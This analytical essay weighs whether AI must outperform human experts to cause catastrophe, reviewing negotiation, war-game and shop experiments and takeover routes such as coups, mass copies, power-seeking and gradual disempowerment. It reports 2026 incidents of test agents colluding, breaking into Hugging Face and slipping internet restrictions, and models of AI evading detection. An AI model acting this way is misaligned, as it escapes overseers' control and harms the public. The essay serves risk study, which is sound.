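If an AI fails 0.5% of the time, an opponent with one attempt will rarely succeed, but one who makes 200 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. That opponent may then be able to reuse the successful tactic on every copy of the same model. A human sales team is harder to exploit in this way, because its members differ and warn one another. But once developers know about the tactic, they can correct the model, and the correction protects every copy.

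The experiment had no human sellers, so it did not test the claim that a person would dismiss these tactics at once. The claim is plausible, but people fall for fake invoices and false emergencies often enough to support a large fraud industry. The experiment did find that AI can fail in ways its opponents would not expect from a person, so a good average against polite students is a poor guide to its results against a determined cheat.

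People's attitude to AI may also change the result. Vaccaro and Curhan report that some studies find strong similarities between how people treat AI and human negotiators, while others find important differences. If people feel less guilt about deceiving a machine, they would try to deceive an AI negotiator more often than a human one.

### War games, Diplomacy and simulated companies

The evidence on strategy is much weaker, because many comparisons only measure whether an AI chooses what experts would choose. Suppose experts pick the better of two options 60% of the time, and an AI agrees with them in 90% of cases. The AI could be right anywhere from 50% of the time, if it is wrong in every disagreement, to 70%, if it is right in every disagreement. High agreement therefore suggests that the AI is not much better or worse than the experts, but it does not show that either chooses well.

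In a war game that Max Lamparth and colleagues reported in 2024, teams of national security experts decided how the United States should respond in an invented crisis with China, and language models faced the same scenario separately. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a team's discussion, its imaginary advisers got along implausibly well. The study's strength is that it used professionals, but they never played against the models, and nobody won or lost. It therefore measured only whether the models, which are now old, behaved like experts.

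The board game Diplomacy tests whether an AI can win against people. Seven players make private deals and then move at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents could adapt during a game, but they did not know they were playing a machine, and most were not experts.

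Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero was strong mainly because of its moves, and that people were better than Cicero at deception and persuasion. So the AI could win a game of alliances without being the best diplomat. Like a chess program, though, Cicero could practise in a way that a foreign ministry can't.

In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge reported on a simulation in which players ran a car company. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, beat the best students and executives on most measures, such as profit. But the simulation's virtual board, which removed poor performers, dismissed it sooner than the best human players. The AI had tuned the company too closely to normal conditions, so it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. That is a real strategic weakness, though one simulation with a few top players is a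 small sample, and the market in it was a set of equations rather than rival executives trying to ruin the company.

None of these results settles how current AI would do against professional strategists. The models tested are at least two years old, and AI has improved greatly since. A better test would put experts and AI on opposing sides of the same crisis, let both use software, and repeat the game until the experts had learned how the AI plays. The game's designers would still have to decide what counts as winning.

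### A shop whose customers wanted bad deals

Most studies lack opponents who know they are facing an AI and can try repeatedly. Anthropic's shop experiment had such opponents. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Most of the customers were Anthropic staff, who enjoyed finding out what they could get away with.

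Staff talked the AI into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, the AI agreed and announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again. A human shopkeeper might have made the same mistake once, but would probably have remembered the lesson for longer.

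In December 2025, Anthropic described a second round with newer models. They had better records of their costs, had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and had another AI as their manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. So part of the improvement came from the kind of rules that human organisations use to protect themselves from a gullible employee.

Staff still found weaknesses. The AI was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until somebody mentioned that American law bans trade in onion futures. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal were even more successful at manipulating the AI that ran their own vending machine. According to Huang and colleagues, the journalists said they needed a PlayStation "for marketing purposes", asked for free snacks for a company event, and showed the AI forged official documents. It gave away snacks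 and accepted deals at a loss.

These trials are informative because the customers adapted. The trials show that models of that period were easy to exploit, but not how much easier than people, because no human ran the shop for comparison. A new employee whose colleagues spent weeks inventing stories to get free snacks might have given some away too. The customers also had little to lose and treated the tests partly as a game.

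Ordinary trade is less demanding. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. This shows that AI can complete everyday sales, but because an AI represented both sides, the project did not test whether it can resist a person who wants to cheat it.

People can also say no to an AI. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, a software maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted.

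AI's clearest wins are in tests where people had no reason to resist, or only one chance to respond. It did worst in the shop, where people knew what they were dealing with and could try a new story every day. This pattern fits the claim that adapting opponents limit AI, but doesn't prove it. The shop also used older models than the persuasion experiments, and nobody has put both the latest systems and human professionals through an equally hostile test.

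| Domain | Human comparison group | Result | Could the people adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion on policy | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | AI ahead at full speed, level with coached debaters at human speed and length | Debaters could, through coaching; listeners did not know whether they faced an AI |
| Charity donations | Professional canvassers | AI's effect more than three times as large | No, one conversation |
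| Forecasting | Superforecasters and tournament entrants | About level on ordinary questions; an AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 | Forecasters could update, but events do not respond to the forecaster |
| Bargaining over a price | Trained business students | GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains, always as buyer | Only within one negotiation |
| Bargaining over a job offer | Trained business students | No significant difference | Only within one negotiation |
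| Crisis war game | National security experts | Broad agreement, with no winner | No, they played separately |
| Diplomacy | Players in an online league | AI in the top tenth | Within each game, without knowing they faced an AI |
| Running a simulated company | Students and executives | AI ahead on most measures but dismissed sooner | No, they did not play against it |
| Running a shop | None | AI lost money at first and did better later, but customers still exploited it | Yes, over many visits |

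## Deciding whether a catastrophe needs AI to match experts or to beat them

AI's weakness against people who know what they are facing and can keep trying protects us only from catastrophes in which AI has to get past such people. A catastrophe here means a great many deaths or a lasting loss of human control over society. People who study AI risk describe at least five routes to catastrophe, which require very different levels of skill.

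| Route | Opponent | Standard the AI must meet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps human attackers | Police, intelligence services and public health agencies | Better help than the attackers could get elsewhere, which may be well below expert parity |
| Many AIs act together | Governments and companies, with whatever AI still works for them | About expert parity, in very large numbers |
| AI replaces the people whose cooperation a coup needs | The rest of the state, and the public | Competence at the work of soldiers and officials, and obedience to the plotters |
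| An AI seeks power alone | People who resist and have AI of their own | Outright superiority, at least in some fields that bring power |
| Control passes to AI gradually | Nobody in particular | Better value than a human worker |

### Helping people who already mean harm

Human attackers bring their own motive and plan, so an AI that helps them doesn't need to understand politics. It only has to remove whatever was stopping them. For people with no scientific training, the obstacle may be a lack of knowledge that any specialist has. A well-funded laboratory already employs specialists, so to help it, AI would have to save them time or solve problems they can't.

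A small improvement in each attacker's chances can matter if there are many attackers. Suppose a hundred groups each have a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI triples each group's chance to 0.3%, every group is still almost certain to fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 26%.

The best evidence on beginners is a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which novices attempted biology laboratory work. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. So few people succeeded that the difference does not show that AI hindered them, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that a chatbot would turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody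 appears to have published a similar one with 2026 models.

Developers' statements about newer models concern more capable attackers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a report on its safety tests, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under the company's safety rules.

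These statements are compatible with the trial, because an expert can check an AI's suggestions and carry out the good ones, while a beginner may be unable to do either. But the statements are weaker evidence than a trial, because they rest on the companies' own assessments, and a company has reasons both to play down a danger and to advertise its model's power.

The bound offers little protection against this route. Hacking and much laboratory work give clear results, so developers can train AI on them. The attackers can supply the political judgment themselves, even if it is poor.

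### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower us by outnumbering us. Developers need far more computing power to train a model than to run one copy of it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of both amounts for an AI that could do any job a person can do at a computer, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

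The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and that training it takes far more resources than running it, so the exact number is not very reliable. But even a hundredth of it would be several million skilled workers who could work around the clock.

Extra copies add labour more reliably than they add judgment. A million copies can read a million contracts, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy's estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ estimates has an error variance of

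$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Suppose one copy's typical error is ten percentage points and the correlation between copies' errors, $\rho$, is 0.5. Averaging a hundred copies reduces the error to about seven points, and averaging a hundred million barely reduces it further. Hundreds of millions of expert-level strategists may therefore plan little better than one expert with an enormous staff.

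That could still be enough, since human governments are in much the same position. The AIs would also need somewhere to operate where people couldn't switch them off. Karnofsky suggests they might recruit human allies with promises, lies or threats, or convince a company that they were working for it. These are political tasks, so a bound on AI would make this route harder. But if human conspirators are also clumsy, an AI that only matched them would sometimes succeed.

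One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one group of AIs could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance would not help if the AIs had goals that differed from ours and were willing to cooperate against us.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provides some evidence. The attackers, in July 2026, were agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems. METR, which evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. So agents from one company can organise themselves on a large scale without permission, but the incident does not show that AIs from rival companies would cooperate, or that any of these agents wanted power.

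### Replacing the people a coup needs

A president who wants to cancel an election needs officers to make arrests and officials to keep working, and any of them may refuse. Suppose ten people must obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. All ten will obey about one time in ten. If obedient machines replace seven of them, only three people still have to obey, and all three will do so about half the time.

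Tom Davidson and colleagues described this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone who runs an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty that would become apparent only after an army or a ministry relied on them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

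In the first two of these cases, the AI only has to do a soldier's or an official's job tolerably well and follow orders that a person might refuse. The plotter can supply the strategy. Past plotters have not needed superhuman ability, since about half of open coup attempts have succeeded. Most of those plotters started with a position inside the state, as the plotters would here.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so the evidence for this route is an argument about what has stopped past coups. The route also depends on armies and ministries first handing over much of their work to machines. Legislators could see that happening and insist, for instance, that people from several institutions approve any order to use force, though a hidden loyalty in the machines would be much harder to detect.

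One reader of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a human plotter might lose power to his own AI. The plotter would have to trust AI to seize power for him, and he could hardly use other people to control it at the same time. An AI with its own goals could then take over without having to defeat the state, because the plotter would already have done so.

### Taking power from people who resist

The bound is most reassuring when an AI must take power alone from people trying to stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the standard analysis of this route. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to over 10% a year later.

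One of his conditions is that the AI outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. He treats this condition as closer to necessary than sufficient for danger, and doubts that any threshold of ability could be both. An AI that outperforms the best individual may still not outperform the best organisations, which will have good technology and AI that does what they want.

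The phrase "some set of tasks" in Carlsmith's condition leaves a gap in the bound. An AI could meet the condition through hacking and engineering, which give quick feedback, while remaining mediocre at politics. It might then steal money and computing power, but it would still have to stay hidden and stop people from taking them back. Carlsmith stresses that the AI would face the defences of its own time at each step, so an AI that could easily break into today's computers might struggle with future ones.

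Some people who work on AI risk propose a higher standard, which is to watch for agents that are "strategically superhuman", meaning better than the best groups of people at getting results in the real world. This standard counts resources as well as reasoning, so an AI that plans brilliantly but runs on a laptop and has no money would not qualify. The standard also rises as human teams acquire better tools, so an AI may become far more capable and still not overtake them.

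Barak and Edelman likewise argue that the AI's real rival is a group of people who have AI of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The second firm wins easily only if an AI in charge adds a great deal that an AI adviser could not. They doubt that it would, because a good adviser can explain its proposal, and checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. They also think boards would refuse to blindly follow a strategy for years if nobody could explain it.

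Their essay also contains some evidence against this. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. If the same happened in strategy, the human chief executive would only slow the firm down. But chess programs reached that point with fast feedback and fixed rules, so their success is weak evidence of how soon, if ever, the same might happen in politics.

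The defenders' AI also has to be on their side. If it is a copy of the AI they are fighting, it may share the same goals or weaknesses. The rebel AI could also use most of the defenders' tools. But the defenders start with control of the police, the banks and the data centres. They could also use AI to find and repair security flaws before anything exploits them, which requires much less political judgment than outwitting an opponent.

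*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's condition for power-seeking AI as the ability to do many important tasks "at or above human level". This lowers the standard from beating the best humans to matching humans. Matching them might be enough if there were many such AIs or if they had powerful human allies. Carlsmith's original wording is more plausible for a single AI that starts with nothing and faces organised resistance.

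### Whether a small advantage could be enough

A few newcomers have sometimes defeated huge states. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, collected three cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived to conquer the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops and sometimes from opponents who had more cannons.

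Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer large territories with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than those of its enemies. He argues that he did not just pick lucky cases, since the three conquerors he discusses came from the same corner of Europe within a generation. He also doubts that weapons alone explain their success. He thinks 500 local warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it.

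The main objection, for which a reader might cite the historians Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann, as well as Jared Diamond, is that the Spanish won mostly because of smallpox. It killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which led to a civil war shortly before Pizarro arrived, and it killed many of the Aztec army's commanders. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century.

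Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos, but dropped that limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again said his overall view had not changed. His best reply is Afonso's victories, since plague played no part in them. But Afonso had better ships and only needed to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. The three cases therefore support the narrower conclusion that a modest advantage can be enough against a state already in crisis, or for a limited aim.

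Cortés also had many local allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, they made up about 99% of the soldiers on his side in the final assault, and many of them wanted to end Aztec rule. They might have described the war as their own revolt with some Spanish help. Much of the written evidence comes from the Spaniards. Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population to excuse their own violence. Writers with that aim may also have exaggerated their own cunning.

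Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors owed their cunning to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports around Africa. An AI would have no such practice at taking over countries. Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might make up for this, but defenders of the bound dispute that. He more usefully suggests that a future conflict might be between two groups of people, one of which relies on AI advisers that end up in charge, as Cortés did after he betrayed the allies who had won the war for him.

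*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly argues that an AI slightly more persuasive than Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon could gain enormous power, as they did. They succeeded despite resistance, which the paper offers as a reply to sceptics who think that power is like an efficient market, in which people quickly notice and resist any new way of gaining it. The AI could back many ambitious people at once, drop those who made no progress, and wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. A few followers in the right positions might be enough.

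This argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on examples of people who succeeded. We have mostly forgotten the would-be dictators who were just as ruthless and persuasive but never gained power. An AI could improve its odds by secretly backing hundreds of such people, but they would compete with one another for the same offices, and one exposed candidate could lead investigators to the rest.

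Trust is another obstacle. In a discussion with readers of Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee argues that people are most open to persuasion by someone they know, preferably face to face, and that an AI starts with no friends. The recent experiments show that AI can change opinions by text better than professional persuaders can, even without friendship, but they do not show that it can make people loyal enough to take serious risks for it. Some people have already damaged their own lives under a chatbot's influence, as *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out, but the people who are easiest to influence may not be the ones who command soldiers or run companies.

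Readers of that essay raise two further doubts. First, if everyone has access to persuasive AI, more people will compete for power, and their efforts may partly cancel out. Second, an AI with millions of followers would still depend on people to run power stations and factories. It might convince them to build robots to do this work, but it would have to keep their trust for years while the robots were built.

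### Losing control without a contest

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI to plot against anyone. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also have influence through voting and consumer choice, but being needed protects them even when they aren't trying to influence the system.

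AI could remove that protection one job at a time. A company that uses AI for more decisions may outcompete one that requires human approval. As people earn less, their spending guides less of the economy. A state that raises most of its money from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from a severe one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

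The standard in this case is value for money. Let $v$ be what an employer believes the work is worth and $c$ what it costs. The employer replaces a person with AI when

$$v_{AI} - c_{AI} > v_{H} - c_{H}$$

If a human adviser costs $200,000 a year and an AI costs $2,000, the employer will keep the person only if their advice seems worth at least $198,000 more. In an unverifiable domain, the lack of feedback that may keep AI from becoming a good strategist also makes it hard for good human strategists to prove that they are worth the difference, and their poor forecasting record makes it harder.

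The objection from human failure is therefore strongest here. AI would not have to beat human experts, and might not even have to match them, as long as it was cheap and the people paying could not tell the difference.

The evidence for this argument is quite indirect. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures for the United States, where pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century and consumer spending is about 70%. These figures confirm that the economy depends on people, but they don't show that this dependence is about to end. Oil-rich monarchies are a partial parallel for a state that does not need its citizens' taxes, but they still need people to run the country.

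*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues do expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost all of society's functions, which requires it to do a wide range of jobs well, though not necessarily better than experts. If AI stayed clearly unreliable at some important jobs, the people who do those jobs would keep some influence. Voters could also reserve posts such as judge and minister for people, though a minister who signs whatever an AI drafts would have little control.

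### How far repeated attempts can replace skill

An AI that usually fails may still succeed if it can try many times. How much this helps depends on what happens after a failure. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

But attempts may fail for a shared reason. Suppose half of all plans are doomed from the start, perhaps because they rely on a misunderstanding of how armies respond, and the AI cannot tell which. The other half have a 10% chance per attempt. A single attempt still has a 5% chance on average, but an AI that makes 20 attempts with the same plan succeeds at least once with probability

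$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 44\%$$

A failure can also alert people who then put an end to the whole campaign. If $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the chance that a failure stops all further attempts, the AI gets to try again with probability $s = (1-p)(1-h)$. Over $n$ attempts, its overall chance is

$$p\,\frac{1 - s^n}{1 - s}$$

With $p$ at 5% and $h$ at 30%, this comes to 15% for 20 attempts. The first five attempts account for 13 of those 15 percentage points, and an unlimited number of attempts would still give a total of about 15%.

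An unskilled AI can still be dangerous if it can keep trying after it fails, but it needs more skill if failure is likely to get it discovered and stopped. To have an even chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, an AI needs only a 3.4% chance of success per attempt. If each failure has a 30% chance of ending the campaign, it needs about 23%.

Defenders can also learn from the AI's failed attempts, even if they don't end its campaign. If each failure lets them halve the AI's chance of success at the next attempt, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, its overall chance is only about 10%, however often it tries. The AI may learn from its failures too, and faster than an organisation can, whereas a coup plotter often gets no second attempt.

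An AI can survive the loss of one copy, which makes it harder to stop than a human conspirator. But if its developer finds the cause and corrects the model, the correction can stop every copy the developer controls. This doesn't apply to copies that have escaped to other computers, so much depends on whether people discover the problem before copies escape.

### What discovery did in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 were eventually detected, but the delays would have given a system that meant to spread time to do so. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of which dated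 from April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

Both companies then halted some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. But on 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much wider pause. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved the public release of its next model.

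Discovery therefore stopped particular activities and made the developers more careful, but it did not prevent another incident two months after the first. Nobody can calculate $h$ from these events. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so this was not a failed attempt to seize power, to which governments would probably react far more strongly. The record also contains only incidents that somebody noticed.

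In 2021 Carlsmith, who calls such incidents "warning shots", gave several reasons not to rely on them. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. A developer who penalises an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so a fall in the number of incidents could mean that AI has become safer or that it has become better at avoiding detection. And some companies may press on even if a rival pauses, because they see less risk or want the profits.

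Karnofsky makes a similar point using civil wars. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. An AI that also waited would make few of the early mistakes that lead to its discovery. But choosing the right moment takes good political judgment, and if the bound holds, the AI might choose badly.

### Poor judgment among defenders

The people who have to stop an AI are also prone to human failure. The officials in Friedman's survey, for example, were too confident even when they dismissed a statement as unlikely. The Inca emperor let Pizarro approach because Pizarro claimed to come in peace. If defenders misjudge threats this badly, an AI may only need to be slightly better at politics than they are.

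Even careful investigators would struggle to identify real attempts to gain control, because harmless faults will greatly outnumber them. Suppose one suspicious incident in 500 is real, and investigators raise the alarm over 90% of the real ones and 5% of the others. Fewer than four alarms in a hundred would then be real. If officials shut down an expensive system after every alarm, they would soon come under pressure to stop, but if they waited for certainty, they might act too late.

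Some defences depend less on judgment. A bank can require two people to approve a large payment, and a laboratory can refuse to let a system connect to the internet whatever reasons the system gives. Anthropic's shop lost less money once its AI had to follow fixed procedures. Rules like these protect a gullible official as well as a shrewd one, though somebody still has to refuse to make exceptions.

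### Harm by mistake

An AI can also cause a catastrophe without outcompeting anyone. If it advises a government during a crisis and wrongly reports that an attack is coming, leaders may start a war that neither side wanted. The AI needs no skill to do this, because people only have to trust it with a dangerous decision. Worse judgment makes such errors more likely, so a bound on AI's strategic ability would increase this risk if people kept relying on AI.

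An AI that overestimates its own chances could also do great damage by trying to seize power, even if it failed. States that started wars since 1945 have usually failed to win them, but the wars still killed people.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect that people could contain most mistakes. A system that is not seeking power can do only as much harm as its existing powers allow, and it won't resist when people try to correct it. But neither limit helps much if somebody has already connected the system to weapons that nobody can recall after launch.
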